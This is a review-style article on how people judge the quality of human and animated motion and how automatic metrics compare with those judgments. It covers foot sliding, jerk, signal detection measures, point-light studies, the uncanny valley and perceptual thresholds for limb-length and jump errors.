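# Human Judgments of Motion Quality and the Automatic Metrics Meant to Match Them

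## How movement is recorded, judged and scored

Motion quality is how good a movement looks, or how well it serves its purpose, when an animated character, a robot or a person performs it. Animators, roboticists, game studios and clinicians all have to judge it, either by asking people to watch or by computing a score from the recorded movement. Asking people is slow, so researchers who build motion generators (programs that produce movement from a text prompt, speech or music) often rely on scores during development and run a human study at the end. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2025) reviews programs that generate gestures for speaking characters and describes the relationship between the common scores and human perception as unclear.

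A motion clip can have a low average joint error and still look wrong to people. Suppose a walking figure reconstructed from video has 24 joints, and in the last frame of a step the planted foot has drifted 30 mm while the other 23 joints are exactly where they should be. The average joint error in that frame is 30/24, or only 1.25 mm. But people notice drifts of this size: *Perceptual evaluation of footskate cleanup* (2011) reports that participants perceived sliding of less than 21 mm in most conditions. Animators call this fault foot sliding, foot skating or footskate. In *The Last Mile to Production Readiness*, Tao, Liu and Ling (2025), of the games company Electronic Arts, trace it to errors in the figure's estimated path through space and in its joint positions. They also describe clips in which the feet are correctly planted but the character seems to glide without weight, because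 the capture software has smoothed the path of the hips too much.

### Skeletons, frames and body models

Motion capture records a performer's movement as a series of poses, one per frame. *Human Motion Generation* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways of storing a pose. A keypoint format lists the coordinates of each joint, while a rotation format lists the angle of each body part relative to the connected part nearer the pelvis. Software can convert angles into positions (forward kinematics) or search for angles that produce given positions (inverse kinematics).

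The format affects where errors show up. In a rotation format, an error at the hip carries down the whole leg, so a one-degree error there moves a foot 90 cm away by about 16 mm. Feet and hands are at the ends of chains of joints, so their positions include the errors of every joint before them.

Many datasets represent the body with SMPL, the Skinned Multi-Person Linear model, instead of a stick figure. SMPL computes a surface of 6,890 points from 82 numbers, three for the rotation of each of 24 joints and ten for body shape. A later version, SMPL-X, adds the hands and face.

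Tracking reflective markers with cameras gives the most accurate data but mostly ties the performer to a studio. Body-worn inertial sensors also work outdoors but are somewhat less accurate. Estimating poses from ordinary video is cheapest but tends to produce more errors. Frame rates also vary. For *UnderPressure* (2022), Mourot, Hoyet and colleagues recorded volunteers with 17 inertial sensors at 240 frames per second. The clips in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), a large collection of human choices between generated motions, run at 24 frames per second and last two and a half seconds.

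### Velocity, acceleration and jerk

Many faults lie in how a pose changes, so researchers compute rates of change from the differences between frames. Velocity is the change in position between neighbouring frames multiplied by the frame rate. The same operation on velocity gives acceleration, and on acceleration it gives jerk, a common measure of jitter. Here is a foot that ought to be standing still, at 20 frames per second:

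| Frame | Position (mm) | Velocity (mm/s) | Acceleration (mm/s²) | Jerk (mm/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | | |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 800 | |
| 4 | 6 | 80 | 800 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | −1,600 | −48,000 |

Five positions yield only two values of jerk, and both are sensitive to small position errors. If the capture system misplaces the foot by one millimetre in frame 3, each jerk value changes by 24,000 mm/s³, half the largest value in the table. This change grows with the cube of the frame rate, so the same error at 240 frames per second would change each value 1,728 times as much. Jerk values from recordings with different frame rates or filtering are therefore not directly comparable.

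A large value need not be a fault either, since a kick or a sudden stop has high jerk even when a real person performs it. *AnimateCanvas* (2026), which presents a motion generator, describes its measures of foot sliding and jitter as proxies, both for this reason and because they depend on thresholds. It counts a foot as touching the ground when it is within 50 mm of the floor, and as sliding when it also moves faster than 300 mm/s. The foot in the table peaks at 80 mm/s. At that speed it could drift 40 mm during a half-second step without being counted as sliding.

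### Ways of asking people

The most familiar method is the rating scale. In *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 101 people ten-second clips of a gesturing avatar and asked for ratings from one to seven. This gives every clip a number, but viewers may use the scale differently, and their ratings can shift with whatever else is in the study.

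When viewers choose between clips, they don't have to decide what a score such as five means. *RoboGesture* (2026) used two-alternative forced choice, in which the viewer has to pick one of two videos, and each of its 100 participants judged 40 pairs. *Motion-Omni* (2026) allowed ties. Nagy and colleagues offered five answers, from a strong preference for one clip to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. They used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes on realism into one rating per system.

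Choosing the better of two clips doesn't show whether either is good. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* therefore let annotators answer "all good" or "all bad" instead of picking the best of four clips. They did so in only 2.3% of 18,260 questions.

To find out how large an error must be before viewers notice it, experimenters add errors of known size to a clean clip. In a same-or-different test, the viewer watches two clips, which may or may not be identical, and says whether they differ. In a two-choice test, the viewer picks the altered clip, and guessing gives 50% correct. Experimenters test many error sizes to find the detection threshold, the size at which viewers reach a fixed rate such as 75% correct. For example, if viewers pick the clip with a sliding foot 55% of the time when the foot slides 5 mm, 75% at 15 mm and 95% at 40 mm (invented figures), the threshold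 is 15 mm. This cutoff is a convention, since these viewers do slightly better than chance even at 5 mm.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Another difficulty is that some people answer yes to "does this foot slide?" more readily than others. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates that readiness from the ability to see the fault. This requires showing people clean clips as well as faulty ones. A yes counts as a hit if the clip is faulty and a false alarm if it is clean.

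Suppose two viewers each watch 100 clips with sliding and 100 without. Viewer A scores 84 hits and 16 false alarms. Viewer B scores 93 hits and 31 false alarms. B catches more slides and might seem to have the sharper eye. The measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For A this is 0.99 − (−0.99), and for B it is 1.48 − (−0.50). Both come to about 2.0, so the two see sliding equally well and B is just quicker to say yes. A third viewer with the same 93 hits but 60 false alarms would have a d′ of only 1.2.

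The measure of bias, c, is minus half the sum of the two z values. It is 0 for A and about −0.5 for B, and negative values mean the viewer leans towards answering yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, caution that d′ is free of bias only if the viewer's internal evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and clean clips. They especially doubt the assumption of equal spread, which a test with graded answers can check but a yes-or-no test cannot.

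Two-choice tests mostly avoid the bias towards answering yes, because viewers pick one of two motions. Viewers may still favour the left or right side of the screen, but *Motion-Omni* evened this out by randomising the sides for each pair.

### Correlation and agreement

Researchers can use Pearson correlation to check whether an automatic score matches human ratings. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each clip, researchers multiply the human rating's difference from the average rating by the score's difference from the average score. They add up these products, then divide by the square root of the product of two sums: the squared differences for the ratings and the squared differences for the scores.

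Suppose viewers rate five clips 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The products of the paired deviations from the means sum to 40, and the squared deviations sum to 10 for the ratings and 250 for the scores, so the Pearson correlation is 40/√2,500, or 0.80. Rank correlations use only the order of the clips, which is the same in both lists, so Spearman's correlation (Pearson correlation computed on ranks) is 1. Kendall's correlation, the share of clip pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is also 1. If the scores of the two lowest-rated clips were swapped, Spearman's would fall to 0.9 and Kendall's to 0.8.

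Correlations also depend on which clips are included. Among 60 generated clips, Milkin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between ratings of human-likeness and ratings of speech timing. Adding 15 clips of real motion capture raised it to 0.81. Viewers rated the real clips highest on both questions, and such a distinct group can raise the overall correlation even though the two ratings are no more closely related among the generated clips.

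Researchers can correlate a metric's scores with human ratings at two levels. Sample-level agreement means that the scores match the ratings of single clips, and model-level agreement means that they match the average ratings of whole systems. A metric can rank four systems exactly as viewers do and still be nearly useless for choosing between two clips from the same system. Four systems can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match the viewers' ranking one time in 24.

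People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any score can match them. Raw agreement can overstate how consistent they are, because raters sometimes agree by chance. If two raters each prefer the left-hand system in 80% of pairs and choose independently, they will agree on 68% of pairs. *Motion-Omni* corrects for chance agreement among its four annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two raters with the same 80% preference who agree on 74% of pairs have a kappa of 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19, which is poor.

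*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* reports that ten annotators were unanimous on 82% of 312 questions. Some of that agreement probably comes from training. The annotators had to pass a pilot test, and their guidelines listed jitter, foot skating and distorted limbs as reasons to reject a clip. Untrained viewers might well agree less.

### Natural, appropriate, feasible

Studies of motion quality often merge questions that have different answers. Naturalness, or human-likeness, is how closely a movement resembles a real person's. Appropriateness, or faithfulness, is how well it fits the text, speech or task it was made for. Physical feasibility is whether a body subject to gravity and friction could perform it. A patient's limp is natural and feasible, but a clinician will still mark it as impaired. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026) distinguishes some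 of these qualities by asking viewers separately about naturalness, fit to the text, coverage of the requested actions and visible faults.

Asking viewers separate questions about realism and fit with speech may not be enough to keep the two judgments apart. The GENEA Challenges are contests in which organisers test many teams' gesture generators under the same conditions. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023) describes the 2022 round, in which all teams worked from the same speech and motion data and the organisers rendered every result in the same way. Nagy and colleagues report that in the first round, in 2020, ratings of how well the gestures fitted the speech had a Pearson correlation above 0.5 with ratings of realism, although the organisers had told viewers to ignore human-likeness. Viewers gave attractive motion credit for matching the speech even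 when the motion did not depend on the speech at all.

To judge realism and fit to speech separately, Nagy and colleagues muted the sound for the realism question. For the speech question, they showed the same motion twice, once with its own audio and once with audio from another moment by the same speaker, so realism could not affect the choice. Viewers favoured the correct audio with a score of about 74% for real motion capture and about 60% for the best generators. Three of the six generators scored near 50%, which is chance. DiffuseStyleGesture came last for realism but tied for best among the generators on fit to speech. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that gestures vague enough to suit any sentence would also score at chance, even if they suited the correct audio well.

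Even with the sound on, viewers may not distinguish between qualities that an experimenter wants to measure separately. In Milkin and colleagues' study, the ratings for speech timing and for match with the speech's content had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the generated clips, so the two questions produced practically the same result.

Feasibility is even harder to judge by eye. *RoboGesture* asked viewers whether motion appeared physically plausible, which measures their impression. *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) runs motions in a physics simulator and shows one that looks realistic but ends in a fall, and another that looks odd but runs without trouble. It grades feasibility by the smallest change that would make a motion obey the simulator's physics. In practice, it measures the change that its trained controller finds, so a poor controller would make a motion seem less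 feasible than it is.

Tao and colleagues take the stricter view that any motion breaking the laws of physics is inherently flawed. This is plainly right for a robot but less obvious for a film character, because viewers can accept a movement that no simulated body completes.

Different kinds of study also answer different questions. A threshold experiment can establish the smallest error viewers detect under the conditions tested, but not how much the error bothers them. Comparing clinicians' ratings with instrument measurements shows whether the clinicians agree with one another and with the instruments. Further evidence is needed to tell whether the ratings or the measurements better predict a patient's recovery. Correlation studies test whether a score ranks clips or systems as people do. A preference model, a network trained on human choices between motions, can be tested on choices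 not used in training, though success shows only that it works for motion similar to its training data. A score is tested hardest when a generator or robot controller is trained to maximise it, because the training can produce high-scoring movements that people were never asked to judge.

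## What viewers see in movement alone, and when a human-like figure looks wrong

Most automatic scores use only the positions or angles of a couple of dozen joints, with no skin, clothing or face. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have shown people very similar displays, in which a few dots represent a moving body. These experiments suggest how much viewers can tell from the joints alone. Other researchers have put the same motion on different bodies and found that the body also affects viewers' judgments.

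### Bodies reduced to dots

The Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson wanted to separate the way a body moves from the way it looks. *Decomposing biological motion* (Troje, 2002) describes how he fixed small lights to an actor's main joints and filmed the scene so that only the lights showed against a dark background. In 1973 Johansson reported that ten to twelve lights gave a compelling impression of a person walking, running or dancing. Psychologists call such films point-light displays and the movement of living things biological motion. According to a Hanover College demonstration page, Johansson's participants could not make out a figure in photographs of the lights, but saw one when the lights moved.

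Viewers can tell much more from the dots than that a person is there. Troje lists studies in which they recognised actions, emotions, particular people and even their own walk. In a 1978 experiment by Barclay, Cutting and Kozlowski, viewers needed about two full cycles of a walk to tell men from women. When the experimenters turned the display upside down, viewers tended to mistake women for men and men for women, so accuracy fell below chance. The experimenters suspected that viewers were reading the shoulders as hips and the hips as shoulders.

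Some of this ability may be innate. *Understanding biological motion through the lens of animate motion processing*, a 2025 paper, points to a preference for biological motion in human infants and in chicks with no visual experience.

Seeing a person in moving dots is a weak test of motion quality, though, because motion from a fairly crude formula can pass it. Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin (1998), in *Perception of human motion with different geometric models*, recall that Cutting produced dot walkers from a simple mathematical model and that viewers easily identified them as human.

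### Judging a weight from the lift

A closed box gives no visible sign of its weight, so someone watching another person lift it has to infer the forces involved from the movement. Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, videotaped a person lifting and carrying a box, with only 21 bright patches visible on the actor and the box. The boxes weighed from 4 to 28 kg, and the 26 observers' estimates rose linearly with the true weight, by an average of 0.87 kg for each extra kilogram. The estimates had a standard deviation of 3.8 kg, which is small enough to tell a light box from a heavy one but too large to tell 10 kg reliably from 12 kg.

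In a further experiment, people watched the lifts live, and the slope rose to 1.00 with a standard deviation of 3.1 kg. When they lifted the boxes themselves, their estimates were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.0 kg, but exaggerated the differences in weight, with a slope of 1.20.

People seem to have limited insight into how they do this. A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Visual perception of lifted weight* (2025), describes pilot tests in which observers watched ordinary lifts and then explained their estimates. Most mentioned facial expressions, visible muscle strain or sounds, and only some mentioned how the body moved. Yet observers still did well when they saw only the patches, which removed all three cues. This is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires that ask viewers why a motion looked wrong.

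It is harder to say which features of the movement matter. Bingham, who continued this line of research in the 1980s, discusses three candidates that Runeson and Frykholm proposed: two ways the lifter leans to keep balance, and the path of the box. Speed alone would be a poor guide, because a lifter can make a box look heavier by raising it slowly.

Hoyet, Multon and colleagues (2010), in *Can We Distinguish Biological Motions of Virtual Humans?*, tested much smaller differences. They recorded people lifting dumbbells of 2 to 10 kg, then showed 18 participants pairs of lifts, one of them always with a 6 kg dumbbell, and asked which weight was heavier. On video, with the dumbbell masked and the lifter's head blurred, participants judged the 2 kg dumbbell lighter 97.5% of the time and the 10 kg dumbbell heavier 75% of the time.

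The results in between are strange. Participants mostly thought the 5 kg lift was heavier than the 6 kg one, and they picked the 7 kg and 8 kg lifts as heavier less than 30% of the time, well below chance. Something in those clips must have misled them. Each weight had only one recording, and one unusually easy-looking 8 kg lift would be enough to produce such a result. Hoyet and colleagues conclude that viewers need a difference of about half the reference weight, but their data were too irregular to estimate a threshold by fitting the usual curve.

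In a separate analysis, the same researchers had found statistically significant differences in joint movement between lifts of weights only 1 kg apart. A score computed from joint movement can therefore reflect differences that viewers don't see. If those differences affect the score much, it won't match viewers' judgments, even though its measurements are correct.

### What gives a walker away

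Troje took a more mathematical approach to the question of which part of a movement viewers use. He recorded 20 men and 20 women on a treadmill, each at a comfortable speed, and reduced the recordings to 15 points on the body. With three coordinates per point, one posture is a list of 45 numbers. He then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few patterns of joint change accounting for most of the variation. Four patterns covered more than 98% of the variation in a person's postures, and each rose and fell almost exactly like a sine wave. He could therefore write a walk as

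p(t) = p₀ + p₁ sin(ωt) + p₂ sin(ωt + φ₂) + p₃ sin(2ωt + φ₃) + p₄ sin(2ωt + φ₄).

Here p(t) is the posture at time t, p₀ is the walker's average posture, and p₁ to p₄ are the four patterns of change. The walking frequency is ω, and the φ terms shift the other patterns in time relative to the first. The average posture and the four patterns have 45 numbers each, and the frequency and three shifts add four more, so 229 numbers describe the whole walk.

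This let Troje separate the average posture from the movement around it. He trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted measurements, to tell men from women, and tested it on each walker after training it on the other 39. With all walkers scaled to the same size, it misclassified 17.5% of them using all the measurements, 27.5% using the average posture alone, and 15% using only the movement. These error rates are probably a little too low, since he chose the number of components that gave the fewest errors on the same walkers.

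He also showed the walkers as dots to 24 students. Those who saw them from the front got about 24% wrong, and those who saw them from the side, 39%. Then he gave every walker the same movement, so that only the average posture differed. Errors rose to 29% from the front and 52% from the side, which is no better than guessing. When he instead gave every walker the same average posture, viewers did almost as well as with the original walks.

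The classifier and the students also tended to have trouble with the same walkers. When both had only the movement, the rank correlation between the classifier's confidence and the students' accuracy on each walker was 0.56. When the classifier had only the movement and the students had only the posture, it was 0.03. This sample-level agreement between human judgments and a measure computed from joints therefore depended heavily on both using the same information. The result doesn't show that an equally simple formula could grade how good a walk looks, because naturalness, unlike a walker's sex, has no correct answer.

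Viewers relied much less on the average posture p₀, which is what remains of a walk after averaging its frames, than on the movement that averaging removes. This suggests that a score should track change over time.

Hoyet, Ryall and colleagues recorded 15 men and 15 women walking, jogging and dancing for *Evaluating the Distinctiveness and Attractiveness of Human Motions on Realistic Virtual Bodies* (2013). They put all the men's motion on one male character and all the women's on one female character, so that viewers couldn't tell people apart by body shape. They also computed an average walk and an average jog for each sex. Viewers in Europe and Korea found these averages among the most attractive motions and among the hardest to recognise.

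A generator that always stayed close to the average might therefore score well on appeal while making every character move alike. Averaging can also fail. The dancers followed the same video, but their timing differed so much that the average dance looked unnatural, and the researchers left it out.

### The same motion on different bodies

In the 1990s, animation researchers presented their results on everything from stick figures to characters with muscles and clothes. Hodgins and colleagues tested whether the choice of body affects how viewers judge its movement. The choice would not matter if viewers used the picture only to track a three-dimensional figure in their heads and judged that figure's movement.

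The researchers took a running figure from a physics simulation and exaggerated the twist of its torso by up to ten times, enlarged the swing of its arms by up to one and a half times, or added a wobble of up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) at the waist, shoulders and neck. Viewers watched pairs of four-second clips and said whether the two motions were the same or different. Each viewer judged 20 pairs with a stick figure and 20 with a body built from polygons, and both clips in a pair always showed the same type of figure.

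The researchers measured sensitivity with

log α = ½ [ln(H/(1 − H)) − ln(F/(1 − F))],

where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, a hit being a differing pair that the viewer called different. It does the same job as d′ but uses the logarithm of the odds instead of a normal curve. Zero is chance, and a viewer with no bias who is right 73% of the time scores 1.0. The last column below takes such a viewer of the stick figure and works out how accurate he or she would be after the average gain from the polygonal body.

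| Alteration | Viewers | Average gain in log α | Standard deviation | Accuracy, starting from 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso twist | 26 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 81% |
| Arm swing | 24 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 80% |
| Wobble | 26 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 85% |

All three gains were statistically significant. Solid body parts may have helped because their familiar shapes make it easier to see how far each part has moved or turned. But the standard deviations are large, so some viewers probably did better with the stick figure. Several viewers were certain they had done better with it when they had done worse.

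The experiments covered only running and only one body of each kind. Hodgins and colleagues warn that stick figures might be better for spotting other alterations. They also took the tests and got nearly everything right with both bodies, so the difference may shrink for animators who know a motion well. Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin (1997) reported two of the three experiments in an earlier version, *Do Geometric Models Affect Judgments of Human Motion?*, where they went further and advised researchers not to present results on stick figures at all. Both versions recommend comparing motions only on the same body, which seems right whichever body is better.

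A character's body can also change how readily people accept its motion as real. In *Anthropomorphism influences perception of computer-animated characters' actions*, Chaminade, Hodgins and Kawato (2007) asked viewers to judge whether the motions of various characters were biological or artificial. Some motions came from human actors. For the rest, an animator designed key poses and software filled in the frames between them. The more human-like the character, the less inclined viewers were to answer "biological". Their ability to tell the two kinds of motion apart changed only for the simplest display, the point lights.

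Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose viewers answer "biological" to 84% of the actors' motions and 31% of the animator's when the character is cartoonish, and to 69% and 16% when it is lifelike. In both cases d′ is about 1.5, but c moves from −0.25 to +0.25. An experimenter who looked only at the actors' motions would see "biological" answers drop from 84% to 69% and might think the motion had got worse, when viewers had only become stricter.

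Brain scans in the same study did not settle why this happens. The bias towards "biological" was associated with more activity in regions involved in thinking about other minds, but the choice of character had no significant effect on brain activity.

The results of the two sets of experiments conflict less than they may seem to, because they used different tasks. Viewers must attend closely to detail to spot a difference between two runs, but they make an overall judgment when they sort motions into biological and artificial. The figure's body could easily affect one task more than the other.

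In the weightlifting experiment, Hoyet and colleagues showed participants the recorded lifts both on video and on a virtual human, and found no significant difference in accuracy. They take this as a sign that the transfer preserves the important properties of the motion. But the p value was 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and with only 18 participants the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Many participants said the virtual lifts seemed lighter, and some said they missed the muscle contractions visible on video. One was slightly bothered that the virtual human's fingers didn't move.

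Moving a recording to another body, which animators call retargeting, can alter the motion. The feet may slide if the new character's thighs and calves have different proportions from the performer's. For their study of walking, jogging and dancing, Hoyet and colleagues limited such errors by choosing actors of similar build, then cleaned up the unwanted foot movement that remained in the walks and jogs. A score computed before retargeting would not reflect any sliding that retargeting introduces.

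### Does movement deepen the uncanny valley?

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a nearly human one suddenly seems eerie. He called this dip the uncanny valley and suggested that movement makes it deeper, so a lifelike android would be more disturbing when it moves than when it stands still. People often use the idea to explain why a realistic game or film character looks wrong, but experiments have given little support to the part about movement.

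*Is it the real deal?*, a 2015 review of research on virtual characters, describes a study by Thompson, Trafton and McKnight (2011) that altered the walk of two computer-generated figures, one human-like and one an abstract mannequin. The study varied the articulation of the joints, the phase (the relative timing of the movements) and the jerk. As each became more natural, viewers found the figures steadily more human and familiar and less eerie. There was no sign of an uncanny valley, and the results did not differ between the two figures.

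That experiment compared only two bodies, so it could not show how the effect of movement changes as a figure becomes more human-like. Piwek, McKay and Pollick (2014) varied both appearance and motion. They found an uncanny valley for appearance, but adding motion made the figures more acceptable, even when the motion was distorted. This contradicts Mori's prediction about movement fairly directly. Viewers may still be able to tell good motion from bad, since they may find a badly moving figure more acceptable than a frozen one. The review also cites a study that did find an influence of movement, and notes that differences in design make the results hard to compare.

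Ayse Saygin and colleagues offer another explanation, that a figure looks wrong when its motion doesn't match its appearance, even if neither is a fault in itself. Viewers expect a body that looks human to move like one, so an android that moves like a machine violates their expectation. A metal robot making the same movements would not, because nobody expects it to move like a person.

Saygin and Stadler (2012) studied such expectations by showing people videos of actions by humans and humanoid robots. Each video went blank for a moment, and the viewer judged whether the action had continued with the right timing when it came back. Viewers' accuracy differed between the android and the more mechanical-looking robot, even though both made the same movements, so appearance affected what people expected to see. But judging the timing of an action is very different from finding the actor eerie.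 An earlier brain-imaging study by Saygin, Chaminade and Ishiguro (2010) found possible signs of the uncanny valley in how the brain responds to such figures, though that link is also indirect.

The behavioural evidence for the mismatch account is mixed. If people expect more of human-like bodies, they should be less inclined to accept a motion on such a body as biological, and Chaminade and colleagues found this. But an unnatural walk should also harm viewers' impressions of a human-like figure more than their impressions of a mannequin, and Thompson and colleagues found no such difference. Perhaps their human-like figure wasn't realistic enough to raise expectations. For now the mismatch account is plausible but unproven, and there is reasonable evidence against the simpler claim that movement deepens the uncanny valley.

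### When the score sees only the skeleton

A metric computed from the skeleton gives a motion the same score whatever body performs it, but viewers may rate the motion differently on different bodies. If a more lifelike character only makes viewers stricter, its ratings may all fall while the order of the clips stays the same. The metric could then still rank clips correctly within one study, but it could not account for the shift in ratings if researchers pooled studies that used different characters.

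A change in sensitivity causes a bigger problem. If viewers of a stick figure can't see a wobble that is plain on a full body, their ratings will barely reflect it. A metric that detects the wobble will then agree poorly with the stick-figure ratings and well with the full-body ratings, although its output is the same in both cases. Researchers who report how well a metric correlates with ratings need to state which body the viewers saw. Rendering every system's motion on the same character, as the GENEA organisers did for gesture generators, makes the comparison fair but doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on another character.

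The camera also affects how viewers judge motion. Troje's viewers made many more errors from the side than from the front, although the three-dimensional motion was identical. Hodgins and colleagues noticed informally that their runner looked jerky when the camera exactly followed the body's accelerations, and more natural when the camera moved at a constant speed. A jerk score computed from the joints would be the same with either camera movement.

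The skeleton also usually leaves out the face, which matters a great deal to viewers. In a 2010 study of animated scenes of an arguing couple, Jessica Hodgins and colleagues compared faults in the face with faults in the body. The facial faults stood out even when the body animation had serious faults. A scene could therefore get a high skeleton score, but viewers could still reject it because of the faces. Some gesture studies remove the face from the display, so their ratings better reflect the body's movement but are less informative about how people would react to the finished character.

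Joint data is still useful, since viewers can get a great deal from a dozen moving dots. But a skeleton score can at best predict judgments for the kind of character and view on which researchers have checked it. The same goes for the error sizes that viewers can detect. A wobble that viewers miss on a stick figure may be obvious on the finished character, so anyone who sets an error limit should test it on the body the audience will see.

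## How large an error must be before people notice it: foot sliding, false physics and timing

Games and virtual reality programs often reuse recorded movements in new situations. A character may have to jump further than the actor did, or react to a push from a different direction, and the software that alters the recording introduces errors. Fixing them takes computing time, so developers want to know which errors viewers miss. Researchers have tried to find out by adding a controlled error to a clean recording and asking people what they see.

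Researchers have measured two kinds of threshold, which are not directly comparable. They find a detection threshold by asking viewers to spot an alteration, and an acceptance threshold by asking whether a clip looks right. The acceptance threshold is usually the error size at which half the answers are yes. A viewer can notice that a ball flies rather fast and still accept the throw, so the acceptance threshold can be much larger than the detection threshold. The acceptance threshold also depends on how strict the viewer is.

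### Sliding feet and their repair

Viewers can easily check a planted foot by eye because the floor gives them a fixed reference. *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters* used motion clips with controlled amounts of slip and a classical procedure to find the level below which viewers no longer noticed it. It also found that a simple camera movement may raise this threshold, probably because the floor then moves across the screen too, and viewers must compare the foot with a moving background. Many games follow the player's character with a camera, so players may overlook more slip than tests with a fixed camera suggest.

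Foot slides must be small to go unnoticed. In *Perceptual evaluation of footskate cleanup*, viewers usually noticed slides of under 21 mm, which is no more than the width of a thumb.

Martin Pražák, Ludovic Hoyet and Carol O'Sullivan, who ran those experiments, also tested whether correcting foot sliding looks worse than leaving it in. One method used inverse kinematics to put the foot back in place and then smoothed its path. The other lengthened the limbs until the foot reached the right spot. Viewers always preferred the repaired clips to the sliding ones, however large the correction, and they preferred limb lengthening to the more complex inverse kinematics method. These preferences show only that sliding looked worse than the repairs, not that the repaired clips looked as good as a clean recording.

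Geometry helps to explain why people would rather watch a leg change length. Suppose the thigh and the calf are each 450 mm long and the leg is straight. To bring the ankle 10 mm closer to the hip without changing either length, the software must bend the knee by 17 degrees, and if it does so within a frame or two, the knee visibly snaps. Stretching the leg avoids the snap and changes its length only slightly. Moving a foot by 21 mm changes its distance from the hip by at most 21 mm, which is 2.3% of a 900 mm leg.

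### Limbs that change length

In *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne come close to answering whether anyone would notice a change of 2.3%. They showed viewers two lines joined at an elbow and described them as an arm resting on a table, seen from above. The shoulder stayed still and the hand moved around a small circle while one or both lines changed length.

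In the easiest version of the experiment, viewers watched two clips and picked the one in which the arm briefly grew and shrank back. Within each block of trials, the arm always changed length at the same posture, and viewers were told after each answer whether it was right. They reached 80% correct when the length changed by 2.7%, close to the 2.9% difference at which people can tell the lengths of two motionless lines apart. When the trials came in random order and the hand went round only once, the threshold rose to 5.6%.

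Harrison and colleagues then asked viewers to also count how often the hand reversed direction. Viewers could report whether the arm had grown or shrunk only if they got the count right. The threshold for the whole arm was now 10.5%. The researchers compared this with the 2.7% from the easiest version and reported an increase of almost 300%. The 5.6% threshold is a fairer baseline because those trials were also unpredictable, and the counting task roughly doubled it.

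Direction turned out to matter as well. In the next experiments the arm changed length slowly, over four seconds, while viewers counted reversals of either the hand or a small, faint dot:

| What viewers counted | Threshold, growing arm | Threshold, shrinking arm |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of the hand | 6.9% | 19.7% |
| Reversals of a dot near the hand's path | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| Reversals of a dot well below the hand | 17.6% | 23.3% |

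The difference in the top row remained when the researchers tested 34 more people. Across all 46, the average thresholds were 8.0% and 18.4%. They attribute the difference to attention, because other experiments suggest that growing objects, unlike shrinking ones, attract the eye. A slow change also attracts less attention than a sudden one. When viewers were counting the distant dot, the threshold rose steadily with the logarithm of the change's duration, from a twentieth of a second to four seconds.

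One of Harrison and colleagues' guidelines for animators is that changes of up to 2.7% will probably go unseen even by someone looking for them. This is too generous, because a viewer who guesses whenever he or she sees nothing, and is right 80% of the time, must be seeing the change in 60% of the trials. The guidelines also set an upper limit of 20%, even for viewers looking elsewhere. That limit is safer for shrinking limbs than for growing ones, because viewers who were counting the distant dot reached the threshold for a growing arm at 17.6%.

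The stimulus was also very plain. A rendered arm has no sharp end points, which could make a change in length harder to see, but the alterations that Hodgins and colleagues tested were easier to spot on solid bodies than on stick figures. The margin looks comfortable for the footskate repair anyway, because people watching a character cross a room are rarely looking for changes in the length of its shin.

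### Bodies in flight

Once a jumper's feet leave the ground, gravity determines the path of the body's centre of mass, apart from a little air resistance. The horizontal speed stays at its take-off value, and the vertical speed after t seconds is

v(t) = v₀ − gt,

where v₀ is the vertical speed at take-off and g is 9.8 m/s². Software that stretches a jump or blends two jumps together easily breaks these rules.

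Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, systematically added errors to recordings of human jumps and measured how well people detected them. Viewers detected errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration.

The equations suggest a reason for the first result. During a jump that lasts half a second, the vertical speed goes from about 2.5 m/s upwards to 2.5 m/s downwards, a change of 4.9 m/s. If an error adds 0.5 m/s to that change, the viewer has to notice that the change is about a tenth too large. The horizontal speed shouldn't change at all, so with an error of the same size the viewer only has to notice that it changed.

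It is harder to explain why people notice added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. Everyday experience may play a part, since moving things often slow down by themselves but rarely speed up without a push. But people's ideas about flight are more complicated than that. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) describe Puchner's old method of aiming cannon, which assumed that the ball rises in a straight line, follows a circular arc and then drops vertically. *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, by Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues, reports that when Hecht and Bertamini showed viewers stick figures and mannequins throwing small objects, the viewers were fairly insensitive to acceleration added early in the flight. Perhaps they expected the object to go on gaining speed after it left the hand. If so, the greater sensitivity to acceleration found with jumping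 bodies may not extend to thrown objects.

People's answers to physics questions don't reliably predict what they will notice. In paper-and-pencil tests from 1980, students predicted that a ball leaving a curved tube would keep curving, when it would go straight. Vicovaro and colleagues point out that people judge such events well when they watch simulations of them.

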